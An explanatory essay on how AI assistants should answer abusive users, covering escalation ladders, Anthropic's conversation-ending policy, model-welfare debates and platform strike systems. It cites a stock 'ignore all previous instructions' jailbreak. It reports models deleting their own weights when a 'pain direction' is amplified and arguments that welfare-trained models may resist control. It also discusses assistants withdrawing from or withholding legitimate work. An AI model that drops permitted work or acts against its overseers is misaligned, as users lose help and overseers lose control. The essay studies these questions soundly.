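# Proportionality and escalation in AI responses to abusive users

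## Abuse of AI assistants and the responses open to them

People insult and threaten AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Siri, often while making legitimate requests. Developers have to decide whether an assistant should carry on, object, warn the user, stop work or shut the user out, and how much provocation should trigger each response. The standard for these choices is proportionality: a response should serve a legitimate aim, be no harsher than necessary, and do more good than harm.

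In an invented case, a user pastes in a function that reads dates from a spreadsheet and asks why it fails on some rows. The assistant's first fix doesn't work, and the user writes that the damn thing still crashes. The second fix breaks something else. "You're useless," the user writes, and pastes the new error. Each of the next three messages also contains an error message, but opens with an insult that has nothing to do with the function, calling the assistant a moron, then garbage, then a pathetic waste of electricity. The user still wants the function fixed, and that request is legitimate.

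### What counts as abuse

Swearing at the crash is frustration, meaning anger about a result or a situation without a sustained attack on the assistant. The last three messages are abuse, meaning insults, slurs, threats or degrading language that a user directs at the assistant. "You're useless" is harder to classify because it is worded like an insult but has the same cause as a complaint. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched about 777,000 English conversations for hostility toward chatbots. Their sample insult is nearly the same line, from a user who complains that the assistant keeps making the same mistake. An assistant that reacts to single messages has to classify every such line. Waiting for repetition mostly avoids this, because the following messages usually show whether the line was frustration or abuse.

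Abuse does not make a request dangerous. A user can politely ask for help poisoning a neighbour, or call the assistant a moron while asking it to sort a list. Refusing the first request is a decision about content, which safety researchers have written a great deal about. The concern here is the second case, where the user is rude but the request is harmless. Zeng and colleagues also treat coercion as a separate category, such as ordering a model to ignore all its previous instructions (a "jailbreak", an attempt to talk a model out of its rules). In their data, jailbreaks cluster in a user's first message, while insults and threats build up as the session goes on. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if much abuse grows out of frustration, as it does in the coding case, though timing alone can't prove it.

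A message can also contain hostile words without being abusive. A novelist may want lines for a bully, a forum moderator may paste in a comment and ask whether it breaks the rules, and a translator may need the English for a Spanish insult. When Zeng and colleagues checked the messages their word patterns had caught, they counted one as mistreatment only if the user was speaking in their own voice and addressing the assistant. They classed quotation, fiction, role-play, code, classification tasks and translation as false positives. After that correction, mistreatment made up about 0.9% of user messages on a site for testing and comparing chatbots, a figure that still includes jailbreaks.

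### The ladder of responses

An escalation ladder is a series of responses, each more restrictive than the last. Seven steps cover most of what assistants and the companies behind them can do.

| Step | In the coding case | What the user loses | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without comment | The assistant corrects the function and ignores the insult | Nothing | The model |
| Redirect | The assistant steers the talk back to the error message | Any reaction to the insult | The model |
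| Set a boundary | The assistant objects to the name-calling, with or without a fix | Nothing if the fix comes too; otherwise that turn's help | The model |
| Warn | The assistant states that more insults will end the conversation | Nothing yet | The model, relying on the product to follow through |
| Pause | The assistant stops for now and leaves a way to resume | Time | The model, or the product if it enforces a wait |
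| End the conversation | The thread closes | The thread and the context in it | The product, often on the model's decision |
| Restrict the account | The user can't use the service for a time, or at all | Access, including for unrelated work | The company |

Boundaries and warnings are easy to confuse in practice. A boundary is an explicit statement about how the user is addressing the assistant, while a warning states a consequence that will follow if the abuse continues, which commits someone to carrying it out. If a model writes "one more insult and I'll close this chat" in a product that can't close chats, the user will learn that the threat was empty as soon as they send another insult.

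Older and simpler bots provide clear examples of the middle steps. In a UNESCO report on gender and digital skills, West, Kraut and Chew (2019) describe Kai, a banking chatbot that sets a boundary by telling users to stop harassing it and redirects personal remarks back to banking. They also describe Poncho, a cartoon cat that delivered weather forecasts until 2018. Poncho responded to profanity with "Uh... rude" and offered the user two buttons, "Sorry" and "Whatever". If the user didn't apologise, Poncho said "OK, well then I think I am going to take a short ..." and stopped the interaction. This pause was fairly gentle because the user had a chance to avoid it and lost only a weather forecast.

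A model can write that it is ending a conversation, but if the message box stays open, the user's next message still reaches it. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from a test with scripted insults. In four conversations, a model announced that it would not continue, and the researchers sent the next insult anyway. In three of the four, the model's next reply contained no such announcement. The term "conversation ending" is therefore best reserved for cases where the product closes the thread.

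How much the user loses when an assistant ends a conversation depends on the product. When Claude, Anthropic's assistant, closes a thread, the user can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message and try again, according to *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025). In a new chat, the programmer with the broken function would have to paste the code in again and explain what has already failed. This is a nuisance, especially after a long session, but the programmer can still get help.

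Restricting an account is a more serious step than ending a chat. Proto's *Banning*, an instruction page from a customer-service software vendor, explains how a business can bar an abusive person from both its AI agents and its human staff. The business sets the length of the ban, from minutes to permanent, according to the number of earlier offences. A customer whose chat is ended can still phone the company or wait for a person, but one banned in this way for something typed to an AI may lose access to human staff as well.

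### Four things that vary separately

The ladder ranks responses by how much they take away, which leaves out much of what a single reply can do. Guey and colleagues therefore coded each reply for whether the assistant withdraws, whether it remains available, whether it does any of the task, and whether it mentions the user's tone.

Withdrawal can be hard or soft. In hard disengagement, the assistant states without conditions that it will not continue, and it offers no way to resume now, later or in another thread. In soft withdrawal, it stops engaging in the current reply but leaves a way to resume. "I'm closing this now, but you're welcome to start a new chat" sounds final but is soft, because the user can resume in a new chat. "I'll go on if the insults stop" isn't hard disengagement either, because it states a condition.

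The other properties combine with these, and with each other, quite freely. The definitions rule out only one pairing, an assistant that leaves for good and also says it is available. Some of the combinations are odder than they look:

- "I can help when you are ready" is an open offer that contains no help. At the most abusive point of the scripted conversations Claude Opus 4.8 offered further help 48 times out of 48 and did some of the task in only 8.
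- A corrected function with no other text does the task, invites nothing and says nothing about tone.
- "Understood. I will leave the conversation here" is hard disengagement without a word of objection. The user may not even learn what they did to bring it on.
- "I can help, but I will not engage with insults" objects and offers help, and the function is still broken.

This matters for proportionality because two replies on the same step can cost the user very different amounts. An objection that arrives with the corrected code costs nothing. The same objection without the code costs the user the thing they came for, which arguably makes it harsher than a warning that comes with a fix, even though the warning sits higher on the ladder. Whoever designs a ladder therefore has to say, for every step below a pause, whether the work goes on. (Even then, "did some of the task" is a low bar. Guey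 and colleagues counted substantive content in the reply, and didn't check whether it was correct or even true to the original request.)

### How assistants have answered abuse so far

Before the current assistants existed, De Angeli, Brahnam and Wallis (2005) asked how a machine should respond to verbal assaults, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Abuse*, from a meeting on the darker side of human-computer interaction. In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) analysed conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky. About 10% of the word stems were abusive, and about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. They concluded that users treat a talking computer as something between an object and a human. Many researchers at the time held that people treat computers socially much as they treat other people, but De Angeli and Brahnam suspected that this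 view rested on data with the nasty parts left out.

IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how a Japanese team sent a robot through a shopping complex in Osaka. The robot asked anyone in its path to step aside and went the other way if they didn't. Children blocked it on purpose, especially in unsupervised groups, and some insulted, kicked or punched it. In *Escaping from Children’s Abuse of Social Robots*, Brscić, Kidokoro and colleagues responded with a statistical model that let the robot predict abuse and leave before it started, which reduced abuse in a real mall. The method doesn't carry over well to an assistant, because a robot that leaves early hardly inconveniences anyone, while an assistant that withdrew on a prediction would abandon people with real requests who had not yet said anything abusive.

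*When users get mean, these chatbots sass back* (Dimitropoulos, 2020) describes how Steve Worswick, who developed the chatbot Mitsuku, tried several escalating responses to abuse. Worswick began with patience, which encouraged more bullying. Mitsuku then gave abusers five warnings, each with a siren, followed by a ban of a few days. The bans improved behaviour but reduced the site's visits and advertising revenue, which shows that a response can curb abuse and still harm the service. Finally, Worswick had Mitsuku insult people back, and by Worswick's account abusers became friendlier. This is one developer's experience with people who had come to chat for fun, and there are no before-and-after counts.

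The big voice assistants took none of these routes. In February 2017 Quartz tested Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Home with sexual insults and demands, repeating each one to see whether the answers became firmer, and mostly they didn't. Siri's first reply to "You're a bitch" was "I'd blush if I could". Alexa often gave thanks for the feedback, Cortana tended to run a web search, and Google Home apologised for not understanding. Siri said "Stop" only after hearing "You're sexy" or a similar line eight times in a row. Repeating "You are a giraffe" didn't have this effect, so Apple had apparently programmed Siri to object to sexual remarks, but only after many of them. Cercas Curry and Rieser, in *#MeToo Alexa*, found a similar pattern in a larger collection of replies. Commercial systems mainly avoided answering, while chatbots with hand-written rules often deflected.

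Amazon changed course first, giving Alexa what it called a "disengagement mode" in spring 2017. Alexa now answered sexually explicit remarks with "I'm not going to respond to that" or said it didn't know what outcome the user had expected. Amazon attributed the change to customer feedback, according to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa’s responses*. Late that year, a petition asked Apple and Amazon to make their assistants push back, and about 17,000 people eventually signed it. West and colleagues report that the petition and the Quartz test are credited with ending the playful replies, but the petition can't have caused Alexa's new mode, which was introduced months earlier.

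*I'd blush if I could*, a 2019 UNESCO report by West and colleagues, takes its title from Siri's earlier reply to an insult. By April 2019, Siri was answering the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that". In the view of West and colleagues, this removed the flirting but left the submissiveness. Assistants would now end or redirect an offensive line of talk, but they very rarely told users that their remarks were inappropriate. West and colleagues argued that, because most of these assistants spoke with a woman's voice by default, hundreds of millions of people were learning that a woman who receives abuse will put up with it.

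On the ladder, the companies had moved from joking to redirecting, while the critics wanted a boundary. Amazon held that Alexa should discourage insults without being snarky, and West and colleagues thought the deeper reason for this approach was that Alexa must never upset a customer. The harm to women was at that point more a plausible argument than a finding, and the report itself recommended studying whether the gendering of assistants changes how men and women behave. There was some evidence on the narrower question of which replies people consider fitting. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) found that polite refusal scored well with raters of all kinds.

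Scripted bots could already end conversations with abusive users before general-purpose assistants such as Anthropic's Claude could. Dimitropoulos reproduces a chat in which a bot from We Build Bots, a firm that makes software for governments, asks what it did wrong, offers to fetch a human, objects to the user's language and then says "Goodbye", all within four replies. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to close conversations in cases that Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*, reported as rare and extreme. Users can lose more when a general-purpose assistant ends a conversation than when a weather bot does, because they bring such assistants their code, letters and unfinished plans.

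In October 2026 Anthropic went further and banned abuse of its models in its usage policy. The ban applies only to users who are cruel repeatedly and, as the company told CBS News, "with no discernible purpose" (*Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026). It does not cover everyday frustration, criticism or genuine testing. The main sanction is closing the conversation, and Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users.

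## Deciding what a response is for and when it is proportionate

Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude started an argument about whom it protects. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) lists the model, the user whose habits may suffer, and everybody else, including people the user talks to afterward and future models trained on the record. A designer has to settle this early because the answer can determine whether an insult deserves a firm objection or no reaction.

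### What a response might achieve

The simplest aim is to finish the user's task. The programmer in the coding case wants a working function, and a designer with only this aim would judge each reply by whether it helps produce one. Objecting to the insults is then worthwhile only if they have started to interfere with the work, for example because the user has stopped pasting in the error messages. Offers of future help count for little, since Guey and colleagues found that an assistant can stay available while doing none of the work.

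Other people want the assistant to discourage habits that users might carry over to human beings. This requires the user to notice the response, so the assistant can't achieve it by silently fixing the function or by closing the thread without an explanation. The assistant can still continue the work, because a user can take in an objection and a corrected function at the same time.

A response might also protect staff or bystanders who read or overhear the exchange. The coding chat has no audience, but a support chat that passes to a human agent and a voice assistant in a family kitchen both do. *Robots are already with us*, in BBC Science Focus, describes a man who had noticed one person at his company repeatedly abusing its internal chatbot and asked whether this was a matter for HR. The article's answer was "we don't know". Robotics and Automation News (2025) quotes a Professor Gong,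 whose study looked at customers who see others mistreat service robots. Gong worries about incivility spreading among bystanders and thinks it may reach human staff, but the claim about staff is conjecture because the study covered only customers.

A response may also be meant to protect the service itself. Two readers commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) guessed that Anthropic wanted to save computing power or keep cruelty out of its training data. Neither motive gives much reason to react to insults. Polite, pointless messages take as much computing power to process as rude ones, so a limit on volume would be a better way to save it. A company can also exclude abusive conversations from its training data without ending them.

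The remaining aim is to protect the model in case it has interests of its own. If insults harm it, ending the conversation stops them immediately, whereas an objection works only if the user heeds it.

Designers who pursued one aim and ignored the rest would build quite different ladders:

| Aim | First clear insult | Insults continue | Highest step worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | Carry on | Redirect to the error message | A pause, once the exchange produces nothing |
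| Discourage habits | Boundary, with the fix | Warning, with the fix | Ending the conversation, with an explanation |
| Protect staff and bystanders | Boundary if others can see it; otherwise carry on | Warning before any handover to a person | Restricting the account |
| Protect the service | Carry on | Limit on volume, whatever the tone | Restricting the account, for floods of messages |
| Guard against harm to the model | Boundary | Ending the conversation, fairly soon | Restricting the account, if the user resumes in new chats |

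In the coding case, nobody else is reading and a few messages don't strain the service, so three possible aims remain for the response: helping with the task, shaping the user's habits, and protecting the model. Only the last two are disputed.

### Accountability and carry-over to people

In *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), Lange, Keeling and colleagues argue that an assistant's engagement should depend on how the user behaves. They base this on friendship. If a friend is abusive to a service worker, we may feel obliged to step in, and if the friend keeps behaving badly, we may keep our distance. They fear that an assistant that stays equally obliging whatever the user does could lead people to expect the same lack of friction from other humans.

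They propose three responses. Distancing means using a cooler tone or offering more basic support, for example when a user uses offensive language. Disengaging means declining particular requests, such as how to cheat in an exam. It is a decision about content and is much narrower than ending a conversation. Discouraging means giving corrective feedback that prompts users to reflect, which they admit is the most paternalistic of the three. Systems should usually start with mild responses and escalate only when a pattern of behaviour or a clear violation warrants it.

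For the coding case, the relevant proposal is distancing, which includes a neutral tone and "lower-level support." The neutral tone seems right because it doesn't make the help any worse. Lower-level support seems doubtful because it could mean worse code, and a programmer who receives worse code without being told why will conclude that the assistant is even less useful than it seemed. Lange and colleagues do suggest brief explanations when a sudden change might be jarring. They also point out that general-purpose assistants are hard to calibrate because they have no defined role, so it isn't obvious which manners apply.

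A deeper difficulty with the friendship model is that a friend who objects to your conduct has known you for years and can be hurt by you. It is at least debatable whether a company's product has the same standing to correct an adult in private. Lange and colleagues call the rationale for their gradual approach "normative rather than empirical" and ask for empirical work on when to use such responses. But their case for preventing spillover depends on the factual claim that how people treat machines affects how they treat each other.

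In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) tested whether the way people treat an AI affects how they then write to a subordinate. Employed Americans with supervisory duties worked with GPT-4o on a public statement about a toy that had made children ill, then on a related ethical dilemma. Some were told to praise the model, some to express anger, and some to blame it by telling it to feel ashamed, while a control group stayed neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten a testing step before a product release. Two raters scored 151 emails without knowing which group each writer was in. On a five-point scale of hostility, emails from the blame group averaged 2.08 and those from the praise group 1.21. The blame group's emails also expressed more disappointment, averaging 2.78 against 1.61.

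So the way participants spoke to the model carried over into their emails, at least for a few minutes. But Bernays and colleagues report differences in the emails only between the blame and praise groups, not between the blame and neutral groups, so blaming may have made people harsher or praising may have made them kinder. The participants were also following instructions, which is different from losing one's temper, and even the blame group's emails were near the mild end of the scale. Most importantly for a designer, the experiment varied what people said to the model but did not control how the model reacted. It therefore offers no evidence that an objection from the assistant would have made the emails friendlier.

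Raters also judged that the model improved its draft statement more when people were angry (3.53 out of 5) than when they were neutral (2.84), while blame made no significant difference. If users get better work by being angry, they will learn to do it. Developers should probably check that an assistant doesn't reward anger in this way before having it criticize users for being rude.

Other research focuses more on humanlike machines than on abuse. PsyPost describes five main experiments on what it calls assimilation-induced dehumanization, the idea that seeing humanlike feeling in machines can lower people's regard for actual humans. In the first, which did not involve anyone insulting a robot, 195 people watched a robot named Atlas either dance or do parkour, and the researchers then looked at how willing they were to mistreat human employees. If the effect is real, an assistant that protests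 as though it were wounded would look more humanlike and might encourage the mistreatment it was trying to prevent, a risk that a dry objection avoids.

Carry-over can also be beneficial. A review from the Sentience Institute cites a study in which a hug from a robot led people to give more to charities for humans. *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, a University of Melbourne article, suggests that young children may be the most affected, since their characters are still forming. This gives some reason to set boundaries earlier in a product for children than in a coding tool for adults.

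Together, these experiments provide modest evidence of a brief carry-over, but none of lasting changes in character or of assistants' objections preventing them. The evidence of carry-over is enough to justify a sentence of objection, which barely inconveniences the user, but it's a poor basis for taking away someone's work.

### The chance that the model has interests

Anthropic let Claude leave conversations mainly as a precaution on the model's behalf. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and that it looks for ways with little downside to reduce risks to Claude's welfare "in case such welfare is possible". Kimmins (2026) reports in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the possibility that Claude is conscious can't be ruled out.

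The argument is that a precaution is worth taking if p × h is greater than c, where p is the probability that abuse harms the model, h is the size of the harm the precaution would prevent, and c is the loss to the user. Nobody can estimate p or h reliably, so in practice the argument relies on c being tiny. A user who has stopped asking for anything and sends only insults loses almost nothing when the thread is closed. The argument is weaker when the user is halfway through repairing a function, because they would lose considerably more.

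Anthropic also had some evidence from pre-release testing. Claude Opus 4 showed what the company called "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and it tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could. But the company's examples are requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable terrorism, and the behaviour arose mainly when users persisted with harmful requests, abuse or both after repeated refusals. These cases are very different from that of a rude programmer with a harmless request.

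*The Pain Axis* (2026), by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, studied 25 open-weight models, whose internals outsiders can inspect. It found a "pain direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear or sadness. The pattern responds to harm aimed at the model. Descriptions of a user's migraine or broken arm produced the lowest reading of the 21 categories of text, below casual chat. SmarterArticles reports that when the researchers strengthened the pattern, models chose far more often to delete files, including their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

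In a follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected the pain direction into models and asked about it in several ways, but the models did not report it. Neither finding settles whether the models feel anything. A model trained on human writing would need some representation of harm to itself to continue a dialogue sensibly, whether or not it had feelings, and a state that a model can't report might still matter morally. The two papers do suggest that a model's statements about its suffering are weak evidence either way.

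Some critics reject the premise that AIs can be harmed. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". William Hughes treats the idea as a joke in The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* and compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a malfunctioning toaster. A Slashdot reader makes a similar comparison to a rock. A defender of the precaution can answer that it requires only a real chance of harm, which a flat denial doesn't reduce to zero. But someone could say the same about the toaster, so defenders need a reason to take language models more seriously. An internal pattern that distinguishes harm to the model from harm to the user is at least a candidate.

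Suleyman's other objection is about consequences and doesn't depend on what models feel. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses to shape the model's values, tells Claude that its moral status is uncertain. Suleyman argues that a system trained to think it may deserve rights will act as though it does, and that people may then be unable to control it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reports that he returned to the subject in a podcast interview around the start of December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports related warnings that the rule encourages users to treat machines as though they had human feelings, and Slashdot's summary mentions unhealthy emotional attachment, though neither identifies the critics. SmarterArticles notes that the rule appears in the same list as bullying people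 and glorifying cruelty to animals, which lends these warnings some support.

These objections apply more to what a company teaches its model and tells its users than to whether it may end a conversation. A notice can read "This conversation has ended because of repeated insults" without making any claim about feelings. A separate program could decide when to end the conversation, so nobody would have to train the model to think about its own welfare. That would address much of Suleyman's concern about control, but it would ignore any preference the model might have about staying.

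According to Slashdot, unnamed critics question how far a company may restrict the way people use a product they've paid for. Anthropic can reply that the user keeps every other conversation and can start a new one. This is a decent answer unless the account has been suspended. The reply also doesn't settle whether ending the conversation was reasonable, since terms of service can permit a response far harsher than the situation needed.

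### The four questions of the proportionality test

Judges in many countries face a similar problem when a government limits someone's rights for the sake of a worthwhile goal. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a dispute about a Treasury order that shut an Iranian bank out of Britain's financial markets, the UK Supreme Court broke proportionality into four questions. In substance, following Lord Reed's version, they are:

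1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Necessity: could a less intrusive measure have been used without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Balance: do the effects on the person outweigh the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it?

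A company that closes a chat is not bound by the questions that apply when a government limits a right, but it can still use them. They set a stricter standard than the principle Lange and colleagues use, which is that a more serious or unambiguous violation justifies a stronger response. An escalation ladder could follow that principle and still be too harsh at every step, for instance by answering mild insults with a day's suspension and severe ones with a permanent ban. Asking whether each response is necessary would reveal the problem, because it means comparing that response with gentler ones.

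The last clause of the balance question allows a designer to count a benefit only to the extent that the response will bring it about. Better manners towards colleagues would be a large benefit, but given the evidence on whether behaviour towards an assistant carries over to people, the designer can count only a small and uncertain share of it.

### Applying the test to a warning

Suppose a programmer calls the assistant a pathetic waste of electricity. The assistant supplies a corrected function and warns that further insults will end the conversation.

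A response to abuse should serve an aim that applies to the conversation at hand. In a private chat, that could be keeping the session productive or, if one accepts the case for precaution, sparing the model possible harm. Discouraging an abusive habit is a more doubtful aim when the user is an adult, but a designer could reasonably include it. Protecting bystanders doesn't qualify because there are none, and getting even with the user is not a legitimate aim.

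A warning might well reduce the insults, as Steve Worswick's warnings and bans did with Mitsuku's users. The programmer is angry because the code keeps breaking, so a working function would probably do more than any warning. But suitability is an easy test to meet, and a warning meets it as long as the product can actually close the thread.

This warning fails the test of necessity because the assistant has not yet tried an objection with no threat attached, such as "I'd rather you didn't call me names. The remaining error comes from the blank dates." That may be enough to stop the insults. A designer needn't require a gentler step that would plainly be useless, but nothing in the coding case suggests that an objection would be. If the assistant had already objected and the insults had continued, the warning would pass.

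Whether the warning is proportionate then depends on whether the response also includes the corrected function. A warning that comes with the fix irritates the programmer for a moment and perhaps makes them anxious about losing the thread, which its modest benefit justifies. Leaving out the fix also loses them a turn's work, and a few unpleasant words in a private chat hardly justify that.

### Applying the test to ending the conversation

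Now suppose the model closes the thread at the same point. This can't help finish the task, so the designer has to justify closing it by the user's habits or the model's interests.

Ending the conversation stops the insults in this thread, but its suitability is uncertain because the programmer can open a new chat and resume them within seconds. It achieves its aim if the aim is to protect a single conversation, but not if it is to protect the model as a whole. It may also fail to improve the programmer's habits, since a programmer who loses the thread without an earlier objection may learn only that the product is unreliable.

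The response clearly fails the necessity test, because the assistant could have objected, given a warning or paused, and it tried none of these. Anthropic's own standard leads to the same result. Under it, Claude should end a chat only if the user asks it to, or as a last resort when several attempts at redirection have failed and no hope of a productive exchange remains. In the coding case there is still hope, because the user sends a new error message with every insult.

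The response also fails the balancing test. The programmer loses the help and, unless they know they can go back and edit an earlier message, the context. The insults were few and nobody else saw them, and the response has benefits only if some contested claims about habits or model welfare are true.

The answer would be different if the function had been working for an hour and the user kept sending nothing but insults after the assistant had objected and then warned them. The gentler steps would have failed, so necessity would be satisfied. With no work left to interrupt, the user would lose very little if the assistant closed the thread, and even a small chance of doing some good could outweigh that loss. This would be true even if the insults were no worse than before.

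## What platform penalties and abusive-caller rules have shown

Whether a warning is proportionate depends partly on whether warnings work, and so far there is little evidence on this from AI assistants. More evidence comes from social networks and game services, which have warned and suspended abusive users for years, and from public bodies that deal with abusive callers.

### How strike systems work

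A strike is a recorded offence that counts towards heavier penalties later. Xbox (2023) compared its strikes to demerit points on a driving licence. The table below shows what happens after ordinary offences on three services. The YouTube column follows YouTube's current help page, and the Xbox column combines the company's announcement with suspension lengths from Dot Esports. The Facebook column follows Meta's *Restricting accounts*, except for how long a strike lasts, which comes from *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, the body that Meta set up to review its moderation.

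| | YouTube | Facebook | Xbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offence | Usually a warning | A warning, which counts as one strike | At least one strike and a one-day suspension |
| Further offences | One week without posting, then two weeks | Limits on some features from two strikes; from seven, bans on posting of 1, 3, 7 and then 30 days | Three days at three strikes, a week at four, two weeks at five, three weeks at six |
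| Top of the ladder | Possible removal of the channel at three strikes in 90 days | Loss of the account if violations continue | One year without social features at eight strikes |
| How long a strike lasts | 90 days | One year | Six months |
| Appeal | Yes | In the app; Meta removes a mistaken strike | To human moderators, within six months, for some penalties |

On YouTube, a user who gets a warning can take a short training course on the policy they broke. The warning expires 90 days after the course if the user doesn't break the same policy again. A strike blocks new uploads for a week and stays on the channel for 90 days, even if the user deletes the video. YouTube tells the user what it took down, which policy the content broke, how this affects the channel and what they can do next. The penalty starts only when the user acknowledges the strike, so it can't run out before they notice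 it.

Xbox gives more strikes for worse conduct. According to Trusted Reviews' *Xbox adds eight-strike policy to curb cheating, swearing and abuse*, swearing or cheating earns one strike, bullying or sexual messages two, and hate speech three. A player with a clean record would be suspended for one day for swearing and three days for hate speech. The suspension covers messaging, party chat and multiplayer games, but players keep their single-player games and everything they have bought, except after the most serious violations. The Xbox Safety Team must review a report and find it accurate before a player is penalized, no matter how many reports there are.

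YouTube and Meta have both made the lower steps of their penalty systems more forgiving. In 2019 YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* introduced a one-time warning that carries no penalty. YouTube later added training, which *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* justifies partly by the income that creators can lose through an unintentional strike. Meta raised the number of strikes needed for a penalty in 2023. Gizmodo quotes two reasons from Monika Bickert, then Facebook's vice president of content policy: explaining a removal prevents re-offending better than quickly restricting the user, and "we know we don't always get it right". The second reason also applies to AI assistants, because one or two false positives can move an innocent user far up a short ladder of penalties. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) quotes the Oversight Board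 welcoming the higher thresholds as a step towards proportionality.

### A ladder with missing steps

All three companies can skip the lower penalties after a severe violation. Meta did this in the Oversight Board's 2026 case, when it permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two images with a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board agreed with the ban because the images were credible threats to shoot a real person, but it found serious faults in Meta's usual system of escalating penalties.

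Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, although the offences were ordinary posts. Instagram offers live broadcasting only to users with more than 1,000 followers, so for many people this penalty changes nothing. The next penalty was losing the account. The Board suggested a read-only mode for a fixed period, which would have stopped the user from posting.

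The Board also found that Meta's published rules contradicted each other. *Restricting accounts* sets the 30-day posting ban at ten strikes, while Meta's *Disabling accounts* allows it after five. A user who reads only one page can't know what penalty the next offence will bring, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing the penalties.

Appeals drew the angriest comments. The Board received more than 750 public submissions on the case, many from people who said that Meta had banned them without a reason they could understand or had rejected their appeal within moments. These people had a grievance, so their accounts don't show how often Meta gets it wrong. The Board thought an appeal was not effective if the company ran the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. Xbox sends appeals to trained human moderators but doesn't accept them for its shorter suspensions.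 That is defensible when the suspension would end before anyone read the appeal, although the strike stays on the player's record for six months.

### What European law requires before a suspension

The EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to suspend certain users and also limits how they may do it. Article 23, in the text from the Council of the European Union, concerns people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform must suspend them, but only after a prior warning and only for a reasonable period. It has to decide case by case, and it must consider at least these factors:

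- the number of illegal items the user posted within a given time
- the proportion they make up of everything the user posted in that time
- the gravity of the misuse, including its consequences
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

The article covers platforms that spread users' posts to the public, and calling an assistant a moron is not illegal content, so the article doesn't govern the coding case. The factors are still useful there. Three of the programmer's six messages contain clear insults, which is a small number but half of the total. In a session of sixty messages, the same three would make up 5% and would look like a brief lapse in a productive session. A rule that only counts insults treats these two users alike. The gravity is low in both cases because nobody else reads the messages. As for intention, the programmer is most likely angry about the code,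 though an assistant can only infer this.

The article also requires platforms to explain their policy in their terms and conditions, with examples of what they consider and how they set the length of a suspension. Article 24 requires them to report how many suspensions they impose. Users can take disputes to a certified out-of-court body for free or for a nominal fee.

Article 23 also requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. This restriction applies only to the complaints system they misused and doesn't take away their account.

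### Abusive callers and patients

A public service usually can't tell an abusive person to go elsewhere, so its rules have to keep some form of access open. In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils, publishes guidance on unreasonable behaviour by complainants. A council should normally first tell the person what is wrong with their behaviour and ask them to change it. If that fails, a senior officer can restrict contact, for example to letters, to one named member of staff or to a fixed time for calls. The council explains the restriction in writing, says how long it will last and reviews it. It still has to consider any new complaint on its merits.

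The council restricts how the person may contact it but still handles the complaint. An assistant does something similar when it stops responding to remarks about itself and helps only with the error message.

In England, a general practice that wants to remove a patient from its list must normally have warned the patient within the previous twelve months. It can remove a patient immediately if the patient has been violent or has made staff fear for their safety, and the practice has reported the incident to the police. Patients removed this way can still see a doctor, because the Special Allocation Scheme assigns them to a practice that has agreed to treat them. A company that bars someone from its chatbot could likewise leave them a phone number or an email address. This matters most when the assistant is the main way to reach a bank, a landlord or a government office.

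### Experiments with warnings

The best test of a warning comes from Twitter in the summer of 2020. For *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues found accounts that Twitter had just suspended and that had probably used hateful language. They selected 4,327 followers of these accounts who used a hateful term in at least 3% of their own tweets, and randomly assigned each to a control group or to one of six warnings. The warnings, sent as public tweets from accounts with about 100 followers, told people that an account they followed had been suspended and that the same could happen to them. Two versions emphasised what a suspended user would lose, two the credibility of the threat and two the legitimacy of the sender.

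Over the following week, the warnings reduced the share of hateful tweets by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a fall of 10%. The average person in the sample tweeted about eight times a day, so this meant roughly two fewer hateful tweets a week for every five people warned. Yildirim and colleagues found no lasting effect in the four weeks after a single warning.

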